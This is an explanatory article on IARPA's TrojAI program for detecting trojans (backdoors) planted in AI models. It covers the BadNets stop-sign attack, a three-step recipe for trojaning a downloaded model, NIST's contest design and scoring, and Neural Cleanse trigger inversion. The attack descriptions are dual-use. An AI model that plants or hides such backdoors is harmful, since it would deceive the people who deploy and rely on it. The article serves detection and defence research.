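# IARPA's TrojAI program and research on detecting trojans in AI models

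## What a trojan in a neural network is and why IARPA funded its detection

TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, was a research program on finding hidden behaviors that someone has planted in an AI model. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, invited applications in 2019 and published the program's final report in January 2026. Outside teams wrote software that estimates the probability that a finished model contains such a behavior, and test laboratories built models to try the software on. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 of these models in the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, and roughly half of them contain a planted behavior.

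The planted behavior is called a trojan, though academic papers often call it a backdoor. It stays dormant until the model receives an input containing the trigger, a feature the attacker chose in advance, such as a sticker in a photograph or an odd phrase in a text.

### A stop sign with a yellow square

The standard example comes from the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), which invited researchers to apply for funding. An image classifier learns to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs by training on labeled photographs. An attacker with access to the training data adds some pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labeled "speed limit sign". The trained model classifies ordinary signs correctly, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. Tests on ordinary photographs don't reveal this, because ordinary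 stop signs have no yellow squares. The attacker can then put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign, and a self-driving car that relies on the model will drive past it without stopping.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had already built this in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a sign detector on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, some of them doctored. The model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. This figure, the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan works, is the attack success rate. They then put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

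On clean images the trojaned model averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a model trained without the trojan, so it would have passed a routine test. The drop was larger on speed-limit signs, where accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. In a second model, which used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on those signs fell to 76.3%. A buyer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, though probably of sloppy training rather than sabotage.

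Gu and colleagues also wrote the definition down formally. Let $F_\Theta$ be a network with parameters $\Theta$. Honest training would produce the parameters $\Theta^*$; the attacker delivers $\Theta^{adv}$ instead. The function $\mathcal{P}(x)$ equals 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The buyer keeps back a private set of test data, $D_{valid}$, and accepts the model only if its accuracy $\mathcal{A}$ on that set reaches some threshold $a^*$. The attacker then has to satisfy two conditions:

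$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \mathcal{P}(x) = 1: \quad \arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

Here $\arg\max$ gives the label with the highest probability, and $l(x)$ is the label the attacker wants. The first condition makes trojans hard to detect because it requires a trojaned model to pass the buyer's acceptance test, so more testing of the same kind does not help.

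The amount of doctored data an attacker needs varies widely. Gu and colleagues successfully attacked a handwritten-digit classifier with doctored images making up 10% of the training set. IARPA wrote in the solicitation of "potentially just a few additional examples", and Reese and colleagues cite later attacks that succeeded with as little as 0.005% of the data.

*BadNets* reported two further results that bear on detection. First, the trojan partly survived reuse of the model. When Gu and colleagues retrained the later layers of a trojaned US sign model on Swedish signs, the new model was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 61.6% accurate on images with the trigger. A model without the trojan, retrained the same way, reached 70.2% on images with the trigger. Second, the last convolutional layer of the US sign models contained groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present.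 Multiplying the weights into those neurons by 20 before the retraining lowered the Swedish model's accuracy to 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean ones. If a trojan has its own neurons, someone who has the finished model could, in principle, find evidence of the trojan in it.

A sticker is the most convenient trigger, but an attacker can also use something that will be in the scene anyway. IARPA's program page, *TrojAI*, gives an example closer to the agency's work, in which a model classifies people as soldiers or civilians by their clothing and a trojan makes it treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The attacker only needs to know when a patch will be there.

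### Adversarial examples and ordinary errors

Models also misclassify stop signs for reasons other than trojans. One is ordinary error, caused perhaps by too few training photographs taken at dusk or a network too small for the task. Nobody planted such an error or has a trigger that sets it off.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The attacker finds the alteration by probing the trained model. Some alterations are too faint for people to see, while others are large and visible. Gu and colleagues cite Evtimov and colleagues, who computed sticker patterns that made an honestly trained network misclassify a stop sign. A trojan attack could also use a sticker on a stop sign, but Evtimov's stickers had to exploit whatever weaknesses the network already had. With a trojan, the attacker chooses the sticker first and trains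 the network to respond to it, so the sticker can be as innocuous as a Post-it. Gu and colleagues also expected trojans to remain possible even if adversarial examples could be prevented, because a trojan relies on what neural networks are meant to do, which is to recognize properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently.

A trojan therefore differs from an accidental weakness in how it got into the model, but a detector has access only to the model, not its history. The U.S. Army Research Office acknowledged in its solicitation that an adversarial example can be the same kind of misclassification as a trojan, except that it is "natural" instead of manufactured. IARPA planned several precautions. The test laboratories would train the models with the latest defenses against adversarial examples, which would make accidental weaknesses rarer. Triggers would have a minimum size and would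 have to work from different angles and in different light. In the first stage, a trigger would cause images of every class to get the same wrong label, a pattern that accidents produce less often. IARPA also hoped that planted weaknesses might have a more precise shape than accidental ones, and that software could learn to tell the two apart.

The precautions helped only so far. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major issue throughout the program. Detectors kept flagging clean models that merely made systematic mistakes, and the teams had to write filters to weed these out. The trouble goes back to the definition. The correct answer for each test model depended on what somebody had done to it during training, while the detector could judge only what the model was like now, and the two come apart whenever an honest model ends up with a weakness that an attacker would have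 been glad to plant. (The program came to call these natural trojans.)

### What researchers knew before 2019

The idea is older than *BadNets*. Geigel (2013) published a proof of concept that he called a neural network trojan, although it was closer to conventional malware. He encoded a malicious program in the weights of a network, and modified code around the network unpacked the program in response to a specific input. Several groups introduced the modern version within months of each other in 2017. *BadNets* appeared in August. In October, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) considered a vendor who sells a ready-trained network with hidden malicious functions in *Neural Trojans*, and tried three countermeasures, including screening inputs for anomalies and retraining the network.

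The same year Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, removed an assumption that had made the attack look demanding. Gu's attacker does the training. Theirs downloads somebody else's published model, never sees the data behind it, and republishes an altered copy. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker picks a shape for the trigger, such as a small logo, and one or a few neurons inside the network. An optimization procedure adjusts the pixels within the shape until they excite those neurons strongly. In the paper's worked example the chosen neuron's value goes from 0.1 to 10.
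2. The attacker manufactures substitute training data. For a face-recognition model this means starting from an average of many faces and adjusting it until the model assigns it to a given person with high confidence. The result mostly looks nothing like that person, but it serves for training.
3. The attacker retrains the layers between the chosen neurons and the output on pairs of these images. The plain image keeps its proper label, and the copy with the trigger gets the label the attacker wants.

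The procedure took minutes to hours. Across five networks, for recognizing faces, speech, age and sentence attitude, and for driving, it added an average of 2.35% to the error on normal data, and the trigger worked on about 97% of inputs. In the demonstration, the face network identified a photograph of Jennifer Lopez, stamped with the trigger, as the actor A.J. Buckley. In their slides for a security conference, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) listed half a dozen public collections of downloadable models and wrote that "we still do not have a mechanism to validate Neural Network models". Xiangyu Zhang and Shiqing Ma, who co-wrote the paper, later joined TrojAI. Their teams worked on trigger inversion, a detection method that also searches for inputs with an outsized effect on a model, but does so to find trojans planted by others.

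Defenses followed quickly, but most required something the buyer of a model does not have. Two methods from November 2018, the spectral signatures of Tran, Li and Madry and the activation clustering of Chen and colleagues, look for unusual clusters in the model's internal representations of its training examples, so they require the training data. SentiNet, from December 2018, examines a suspicious input for a trigger, while STRIP blends an incoming image with others and checks whether the prediction stays unusually constant. Both can detect a trojan only once an attacker uses the trigger. Fine-Pruning tries to repair a model by removing neurons that ordinary inputs leave inactive, but it does not determine whether the model has a trojan. Neural Cleanse (2019) came closest to what IARPA wanted because it reconstructs possible triggers from the model itself. However, IARPA objected that such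 work had looked for triggers at fixed pixels, whereas a sticker on a real sign varies in position, angle and lighting from image to image.

Trojans and the first ways of detecting them therefore predate TrojAI. By early 2019 attackers had at least two practical methods, and defenders had half a dozen partial solutions, each tested by its inventors on models they had made themselves. The final report's account of mapping out the threat and pioneering "foundational detection methods" makes a government program's potential contribution seem more obvious than it is.

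### IARPA and the course of the program

IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. IARPA pays outside organizations to do research under fixed-term programs. The Cipher Brief's *Seeking the Security Flaws in Booming Technologies*, based on a 2019 conversation with Stacey Dixon, then IARPA's director, describes these programs as high-risk, high-payoff investments.

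IARPA first proposed TrojAI publicly on 7 December 2018, when it posted a draft solicitation and asked industry for comments by 4 January, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA*. On 26 February 2019 it held a proposers' day, a briefing for would-be applicants. The event also covered SAILS, a program on privacy leaks from AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *IARPA Sets Proposers Day Session for Two AI Related Programs*. IARPA released the final solicitation on 2 May through the Army Research Office, which handled the awards as unclassified basic research. Full proposals were due on 25 July, and work began in 2020.

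IARPA said in the solicitation that the goal was "to combat such Trojan attacks by inspecting AIs for Trojans". It planned a modest two-year program with stages of rising difficulty. In each stage, the detectors were to close half the gap between random guessing and a perfect score. IARPA told applicants that the program would involve eight to ten senior researchers at 20% of their time, plus 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year. The senior researchers' time would equal that of about two full-time scientists across all the awards.

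IARPA envisioned TrojAI as a two-year effort and then expanded it, the agency acknowledges in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). Image classifiers came first, in June 2020, and language tasks followed in 2021. The second phase, from 2022, extended detection to more kinds of AI, including models for spotting malware and for playing simple games. It also added mitigation, which means removing a trojan while keeping the model useful. Large language models were added only after Meta released the weights of LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. Jeff Alstott managed the program at the start and Kristopher Reese at the end. The final report is dated 23 January 2026.

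The main contracts went to four performers, IARPA's term for funded research teams: the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, the defense contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. University groups worked alongside them, including teams from Purdue, Indiana University Bloomington, the University of California San Diego, Boston University and Stony Brook. Separate institutions handled testing and evaluation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, ran the test system and the public leaderboard, with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon and Sandia National Laboratories as partners.

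The solicitation describes the awardees as a single team, "not competing against each other", who would hold weekly calls and publish their code as they went. Looking back, Reese and colleagues describe "competitive rounds" and a leaderboard that ranked each team's results. Both descriptions can be true, but researchers whose scores appeared in a public table next to three others may not have felt much like members of one team.

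### The buyer and the finished model

A threat model specifies who attacks, what they can do, and what the defender has to work with. In TrojAI's threat model, the defender is a buyer who receives a finished model from a contractor or a public website and must decide whether to deploy it without knowing how it was trained. IARPA focused on this late stage because it argued that the earlier ones could not realistically be secured. Training sets can contain a billion scraped or crowdsourced items, too many to check by hand. Many models are adapted from other people's models, and *BadNets* had shown that trojans can survive adaptation. Even a trustworthy vendor might store or deliver the model carelessly.

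The detector in this setting has access to the network's architecture, all of its weights, the source code, the compiled program, and sometimes a few clean example inputs. It may run the model as often as time allows. It does not have access to the training data, the training logs, or any input containing the real trigger.

IARPA ruled out several approaches to detection. Teams could not put a human in the loop at test time, since their software had to run unattended on models they would never see. They could not try every possible trigger, or compare the model with a known untampered copy, which is a sensible check when such a copy exists but is impossible for a network that a contractor trained to order. Detectors could not depend on knowing how the attacker had inserted the trojan. IARPA also declined to pay for new attacks, including attacks designed to evade detection, so nobody in the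 program had the job of beating the detectors, though IARPA reserved the right to use any attacks that others published.

TrojAI's largest omission was cleaning the training data. Reese and colleagues put it outside the scope of the initial efforts, though it received some limited exploration later. That scope is realistic for a buyer with no access to the data, but it leaves an attacker's most obvious way in unguarded for an organization that trains its own models. The final report describes how an attacker could buy expired web domains that still host pieces of well-known datasets and serve altered files from them. Its closing advice is to combine several layers of protection, including careful data sourcing and checks on a model's origin.

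The plan also did little to address trojans in a network's architecture. IARPA intended to start with mislabeled training data and possibly move on to poisoned examples with correct labels and direct editing of the weights. It did not expect the choice of method to matter much for detection. In an architecture backdoor, the attacker instead alters a building block of the network, such as an activation function or a pooling layer, and can leave both the data and the weights unchanged. Reese and colleagues call these backdoors less common but "highly insidious". A detector trained only to recognize tampered weights could easily miss one.

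## How a TrojAI round was built, run and scored

TrojAI's contests left out architecture backdoors. Reese and colleagues reason that a buyer can find one fairly easily by comparing the delivered network with the published design, although the same report elsewhere calls such backdoors "highly insidious". The test laboratories hid every trojan in a model's weights and issued the models in rounds. Each round was a contest with its own task, collection of models and leaderboard.

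*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes NIST's role as making reference datasets and running a challenge on models that contestants could not see. This section follows the June 2020 round, which NIST named image-classification-jun2020 and which is commonly called Round 1, from start to finish.

### Making the models

Round 1 consisted of 1,200 traffic-sign classifiers. To make training images, NIST pasted artificial signs onto pictures of road scenes. For a trojaned model, it also added a trigger, such as a colored polygon, to some of the images and changed their labels. It then trained each network on these images from random weights. According to *Cassandra* (2020), a paper on a detector that entered the contest, half the models contained a trojan, and the networks used three standard designs (Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and ResNet50). The triggers varied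 in color, size and shape. On ordinary images, the trojaned models were about as accurate as the clean ones.

NIST trained the classifiers in the early image rounds to more than 99% accuracy to limit false positives from ordinary errors. Over the whole program, it put 19,264 models in the official datasets and left out another 28,235, either because they missed its accuracy requirements or because it had made more than it needed.

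NIST published 1,000 of the Round 1 models as a training set and told contestants which ones had trojans. It kept back 100 as a test set and another 100 as a holdout set. The task was a standard classification problem, except that each example was an entire neural network, labeled "trojaned" or "clean".

### Running the detectors

Contestants never received the test models. They sent their software to NIST as a Singularity container, a single file that holds a program along with all the libraries it needs. A submission then went through four steps:

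1. The contestant uploaded the container to Google Drive and shared it with NIST. About every ten minutes, NIST's server checked for new files. The server had to start every connection itself, because NIST's security policy allowed no incoming ones.
2. The server copied the container into a virtual machine, a walled-off simulated computer with its own graphics processor, and cut the machine's network access.
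3. The container examined each test model and produced a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the model had a trojan.
4. The server calculated the scores, posted them on the public leaderboard and sent the logs to that contestant alone.

A team could submit roughly every 12 hours. NIST also ran a small "smoke test" server, loaded with a few of the published models, where teams could check whether their software crashed before using a real attempt. NIST didn't vet the code it ran. It relied on the isolation and on a named contact at each team's institution whom it could call if something odd happened.

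NIST ran teams' code on its own server instead of sending them the test models. A researcher who had the models could have inspected their outputs, noticed something strange and worked out the answer by hand. That would have broken IARPA's rule against human help, and leaderboard scores would have depended partly on how patiently researchers inspected the models. Sending out the models would have been much simpler for the teams, because researchers usually run their own code and fix it when it breaks. On NIST's server, a team that was debugging had to wait for one ten-minute cycle to start the job and another to see what went wrong.

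For official results, NIST later also required the container to be able to retrain itself on a new population of similar models, so that the program would end up with usable software as well as a record of scores.

### The pass mark and the holdout set

NIST scored Round 1 by cross-entropy. Let $y_i$ be 1 if model $i$ has a trojan and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_i$ be the detector's estimated probability. Over $N$ models the score is

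$$CE = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Only one of the two terms counts for each model. If the model has a trojan, the penalty is $-\ln p_i$, which is close to zero when the detector is confidently right and grows without limit as $p_i$ approaches zero. A perfect detector scores 0, while one that answers 0.5 for every model always scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. IARPA had asked for detectors to close half the gap between those two scores, so the pass mark was 0.3465.

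The test models were secret, but teams learned something about them from the score each submission received. A team that submits twice a day and keeps whatever change lowers its score can climb the leaderboard without getting better at finding trojans. Reese and colleagues call this "a sort of manual gradient ascent". To guard against it, NIST used a separate holdout set and ran it only on submissions that had already passed on the test set, so teams had no earlier holdout scores to tune against.

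Five submissions from four teams passed in July 2020. NIST published their holdout scores on 3 August in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*, and the final report gives the test scores:

| Submission | Test score | Holdout score | 95% margin on holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| IceTorch, 24 July | 0.328 | 0.225 | ±0.098 |
| IceTorch, 27 July | 0.341 | 0.233 | ±0.083 |
| Perspecta, 25 July | 0.303 | 0.281 | ±0.117 |
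| trojaicy, 25 July | 0.346 | 0.399 | ±0.123 |
| Cassandra-XF, 25 July | 0.343 | 0.414 | ±0.127 |

NIST concluded that "we collectively haven't over-fit the test dataset". That seems fair for IceTorch and Perspecta, which did better on the holdout models than on the test models. The other two teams would have failed. With only 100 models, though, none of the five results is very precise, and either of those two teams might have passed on a different sample.

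### 27 datasets and shrinking training sets

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 named rounds from June 2020 to December 2024, plus a preliminary round0 whose models are not in the final report's total. Grouped by domain, the totals are:

| Domain | Datasets | Training | Test | Holdout | All models | Size (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | 4,694 | 1,060 | 1,036 | 6,790 | 1,042 |
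| Text tasks | 6 | 2,346 | 2,388 | 2,148 | 6,882 | 1,088 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 852 | 858 | 858 | 2,568 | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 588 | 662 | 662 | 1,912 | 61 |
| Object detection | 2 | 265 | 329 | 324 | 918 | 208 |
| Large language models | 3 | 25 | 169 | 0 | 194 | 815 |
| Total | 27 | 8,770 | 5,466 | 5,028 | 19,264 | 3,259 |

Image classifiers and small text models make up 71% of the collection, while large language models account for 1% of the models and 25% of the stored data. The computing needed for training explains much of this imbalance. Even a simple image classifier took five to ten hours to train on an A100, a high-end graphics processor, and language models in the program had up to 9 billion parameters. None of the three language-model rounds had a holdout set, so NIST couldn't check them for overfitting as it had for Round 1.

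NIST also deliberately reduced the number of training models it gave contestants. The sentiment-classification round of March 2021 had 1,656, and the next round, in April, had 48. By October 2024, the round on removing trojans from language models had only two training models. A detector that needs a thousand labeled models of the right kind isn't much use to a buyer who has one suspicious model and perhaps a clean one like it. NIST wanted detectors that already worked in general and needed only a little adjustment for a new kind of model. The decline wasn't steady (a network-traffic round in March 2024 had 384 training models), but few later rounds provided nearly as many as those in 2020.

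### Why the program changed its main score

Cross-entropy measures both how well a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones and how closely its probabilities match how often models are actually trojaned, which is called calibration. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only the ranking. It is the share of all possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean model in which the detector gave the trojaned model the higher probability, with a tie counting as half.

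A detector can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose it answers 0.99 and 0.99 for two trojaned models, and 0.95 and 0.05 for two clean ones. The columns on the right show the result if the detector's developers clip its answers, raising any below 0.1 to 0.1 and lowering any above 0.9 to 0.9.

| Model | Answer | Penalty | Clipped answer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
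| Trojaned | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Clean | 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| Clean | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Cross-entropy (average penalty) | | 0.77 | | 0.65 |
| AUC | | 1.00 | | 0.75 |

The original answers rank the models perfectly, since both trojaned models score above both clean ones. But a single overconfident answer raises the cross-entropy to 0.77, which is worse than the 0.69 for a detector that always outputs 0.5. Clipping improves the cross-entropy but loses ranking information, because the first clean model now ties with the trojaned ones.

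Teams noticed this quickly. In the September 2022 image round, one team lowered its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 over about 14 submissions, while its AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. The team was adjusting its probabilities and had mostly stopped getting better at telling trojaned models from clean ones. In Round 3, one team's detectors output only two or three different probabilities across 288 test models.

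The most extreme case came from the PDF-malware round of December 2022. One submission gave each model a probability of either 0 or 0.92. It had the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, with an AUC of 0.958. Another submission, which used a full range of probabilities, had the best AUC, 0.992, but a cross-entropy of 0.244. If half of the 120 test models had trojans, the first submission's scores match those of a detector that caught all 60 trojaned models and wrongly flagged five clean ones. Of those 65 flagged models, 92% had trojans, so 0.92 was almost exactly the right probability to give them. The zeros were risky because giving a trojaned model a probability of 0 carries an unlimited penalty.

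So calibration wasn't only a trick for winning. A buyer who hears "92%" would like that to be true 92% of the time. Still, the program was paying for better ways to find trojans, and its teams were spending their submissions on the output numbers. NIST eventually made AUC the main score for detection. (Rounds on removing trojans had their own score, called fidelity.)

A team can improve its cross-entropy by making its ranking of models worse. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which reports both scores, is therefore not quite right to describe cross-entropy as "strictly more difficult" than AUC on the grounds that it also tests calibration. AUC is limited too, because it is computed without choosing a cutoff, and a buyer has to choose one. A detector that gives every clean model 0.97 and every trojaned model 0.98 has a perfect AUC, but a buyer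 with one model and a score of 0.97 would probably throw away a clean model.

### Overfitting and performance on other rounds

After the contests, the evaluators used the February 2021 image round, Round 4, to look for overfitting in the submissions, which here means memorizing the models a detector has seen instead of learning what trojans have in common. They ran submissions on all three sets and compared the results over time.

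The entries from the team Perspecta-PurdueRutgers show the pattern most clearly. Its first submission did badly on the training, test and holdout models. The next three did very well on the training models but badly on the other two sets. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it passed. The evaluators found some overfitting to the training set among the teams they examined. They found no sign that any of those teams had extracted the test set through repeated submissions, since test scores weren't much better than holdout scores.

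Other rounds look less reassuring. In the question-answering round of September 2021, the submission with the best test score went from 0.307 on the test set to 0.436 on the holdout set. In the final report's tables for Rounds 1 to 9, three rounds (2, 8 and 9) had at least one submission that beat 0.3465 on the test set but none that did on the holdout set. The best holdout scores in those rounds were 0.383, 0.399 and 0.391, though some holdout results are missing for Rounds 2 and 9. This can happen without anyone deliberately probing the test set, because if a team submits dozens of versions and the leaderboard shows the best one, that version will tend to have been lucky. The leaderboard therefore made detection look somewhat easier than it was.

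The evaluators also tested detectors on models from other rounds. They could do this only within a single type of task, so they used three consecutive image rounds, from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. ARM-UCSD's December detectors did well on December's models but poorly on the other two sets. An SRI team's February detectors did well on February's models but not on the earlier ones. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did better with each round, and some of its February detectors also did well on August's models and acceptably on December's.

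The evaluators count that last result as a success for the program, but it is a limited one. All three rounds used synthetic traffic signs and ran within about half a year, so conditions changed about as little as anyone could have arranged, and most teams' detectors still struggled. In *Results*, its guide to the leaderboard, NIST warned that the scores indicate performance only on "the specific dataset the detector was evaluated on" and not the general quality of a method. Given these results, that warning, a line near the bottom of a documentation page, deserved more prominence.

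### Sensitivity to a detector's settings

A detector has settings of its own, which its authors choose and which someone else would have to choose again when retraining it for a new kind of model. The evaluators took two high-scoring detectors, varied one retraining setting at a time across 128 values, retrained the detector each time and ran it on 119 models. That gave 15,232 answers per setting, and they counted how many fell on the wrong side of 0.5. (Reese and colleagues call this the object-detection round, though the attack names in the analysis suggest that it was the PDF-malware round.)

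The first detector, ICSI-2, had an AUC of 0.987 with its developers' settings. It used gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. When the evaluators varied how many features each tree could consider, 21% of the detector's answers were wrong. The share was 10% when they varied the learning rate, which controls how much each new tree changes the result, and 1% when they varied the minimum number of examples at the end of a branch. The second detector, from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, had an AUC of 0.992. Its share of wrong answers varied less, from 7% to 9% depending on which setting the evaluators changed, and the learning rate mattered most.

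This is a small sample. The evaluators tried two standard methods that divide the variation in a detector's answers among its settings, but these needed too many runs to be practical. Even so, ICSI-2's results suggest that a high leaderboard score can depend on settings that suit the contest's models, and the same settings may not work when someone retrains the detector on different models.

The Johns Hopkins laboratory studied which features of the test models affected the scores. Using software that looks for causal links in data, it found a possible effect of adversarial training in both an image round and a text round. NIST had used adversarial training partly to make accidental weaknesses rarer and hadn't meant it to affect how visible the trojans were. The effect in the image round looked small. That round showed more clearly that models with two triggers were easier to catch than models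 with one.

### Combining detectors

If several detectors make different mistakes, combining their answers should cancel out some of the mistakes. The evaluators cite Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which shows that if each voter is slightly better than chance, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. The original theorem assumes that the voters judge independently.

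To test the idea on Rounds 1 to 9, the evaluators took the submissions with a test score below 0.44 and trained a second, small model to combine their answers into one. They tried LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops unneeded inputs, and a support vector machine (SVM). They trained both on the submissions' test-set answers and checked them on the holdout set.

A combination came first on the test set in all nine rounds, but this means little because the combinations had been trained on that set. On the holdout set, a combination won in five rounds and lost in four. Some of the wins were large. In Round 3, LASSO scored 0.171 against 0.293 for the best single detector, and in Round 7 the SVM scored 0.188 against 0.322. But LASSO scored 0.716 in Round 2 and the SVM scored 0.701 in Round 8, both worse than answering 0.5 every time.

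The average absolute change between test and holdout scores was 14% for the best single detectors, 51% for LASSO and 60% for the SVM. The evaluators concluded that a single good detector was more reliable, and they suspected that the combined detectors weren't independent. The average correlation between two detectors' answers ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across rounds, and many of the detectors were successive versions of the same team's software.

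Johns Hopkins had got more encouraging results with another method, bagged decision trees, which beat the best single submission in ten of eleven rounds. In Round 5 it lowered the cross-entropy from 0.252 to 0.134. However, this was an easier check than the separate holdout models, because the study trained and checked its combinations on different portions of the same test set and had picked the submissions for their scores on that set.

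The evaluators also tried to choose a better set of detectors to combine. They measured how similarly each pair of detectors ranked the models, grouped similar detectors and kept the best from each group. In Round 3 this reduced 17 eligible detectors from three teams to seven. They then removed detectors that contributed little and combined the rest using random forests (collections of decision trees). With all 17 included, no single detector had mattered much, probably because each had near-copies in the set. Reese and colleagues report that combining detectors can improve detection, particularly when they come from several teams, which is an argument for funding more than one team.

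## Image and text rounds: reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion is a way to inspect a model for a trojan by trying to rebuild the trigger. A detector takes ordinary inputs and searches for a small change that makes the model give the same answer to all of them. If that change is suspiciously easy to find, the detector treats it as evidence of a trojan. TrojAI's performers used trigger inversion throughout the image-classification rounds of 2020 to 2022 and in most of the text rounds that began in 2021. Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the contests.

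Images were a convenient place to start because a pixel can get slightly brighter or darker, so a program can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect an image network's answer. These effects make up the gradient, which the search for a trigger uses to choose its next change.

The Round 1 models sorted invented traffic signs into five classes. According to the round's documentation page, *image-classification-jun2020*, NIST chose the signs from a pool of 600 and varied the rain, fog, viewing angle, rotation and position across images. The trigger was a polygon of a single random color, with 3 to 12 sides, on the face of the sign. It covered roughly 6% or 20% of the sign and appeared in roughly 10% or 50% of the target class's training images. To see whether trigger size, the share of images containing the trigger or the network's design made trojans harder to find, NIST plotted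 detection scores against all three and found no clear pattern.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is based on how much images must be changed to alter a model's answer. In a clean model, making pictures of every other sign come out as "stop sign" takes a large change, because it has to override whatever the pictures show. If the model has been trojaned to answer "stop sign" whenever a certain sticker is present, adding that sticker is enough. The smallest change that produces the attacker's target label therefore can't be larger than the trigger, while the other labels should need much larger changes.

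The method assumes that the defender has the model and some correctly labeled clean images. It works as follows:

1. Pick one label, $y_t$, and suppose that it is the attacker's target.
2. Search for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that together turn clean images into images the model labels $y_t$. The pattern holds a color for every pixel. The mask holds a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original.
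3. Penalize large masks during the search, so that it settles on the smallest change that works.
4. Repeat the search for every label the model can give.
5. Check whether one label needed a much smaller mask than the rest.

For a clean image $x$, the altered image $x'$ at pixel $(i,j)$ and color channel $c$ is

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

and the search solves

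$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X$ is the set of clean images, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the supposed target. The size of the mask, $|m|$, is the sum of its entries, so a mask that fully replaces a 4-by-4 square has size 16. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalizes size. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search to keep the success rate above 99%, because too large a weight would favor an empty mask.

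The outlier test in step 5 uses medians, which a single extreme value barely moves. Suppose three models have seven labels each, and the searches end with these (invented) mask sizes:

| | Model A: trigger works on every class | Model B: trigger works on one class | Model C: clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 92 | 92 | 98 |
| Label 2 | 105 | 105 | 101 |
| Label 3 | 88 | 88 | 99 |
| Label 4 | 21 | 80 | 90 |
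| Label 5 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Label 6 | 110 | 110 | 102 |
| Label 7 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Median size | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Median distance from that median | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| The same, times 1.4826 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 3.0 |
| Anomaly index of label 4 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

In model A the median mask size is 97. The seven sizes lie 5, 8, 9, 76, 0, 13 and 3 away from it, and the median of those distances is 8. Multiplying 8 by 1.4826 gives 11.9, which estimates the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Label 4's mask size is 76 below the median, and 76 divided by 11.9 gives an anomaly index of 6.4. Wang and colleagues flag any label with an index above 2 if its mask is unusually small, so the test flags label 4 and correctly identifies model A as trojaned.

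The test misses model B, which also has a trojan targeting label 4. That trigger works on only one class, so a change that moves images from every other class to label 4 still has to be large. Model C is clean, but the test flags it because its sizes are so close together that an ordinary difference of 9 counts as an outlier. Both kinds of mistake occurred in TrojAI.

Wang and colleagues got better results on their own models. Their six trojaned networks, which recognized digits, traffic signs or faces, all had an index above 3, while the clean counterparts all stayed below 2. The method flagged some wrong labels in two of the trojaned networks, but it also flagged the true target in both. One of the two, a face recognizer with 1,283 labels, had 23 of these false alarms.

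The method of Wang and colleagues didn't always rebuild the attacker's trigger. In one face model, the real trigger covered 576 pixels and the rebuilt one had a mask size of 171. In two models trojaned by the method of Liu, Ma and colleagues, the rebuilt triggers were far smaller than the originals and appeared in a different part of the image. Wang and colleagues explain that the penalty removes pixels the trojan doesn't need, and that the network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape. The mismatch hardly matters for detection, because a trigger that works is enough evidence of a trojan. But someone who uses the rebuilt trigger to find the attacker's sticker on a real road sign could look for the wrong pattern.

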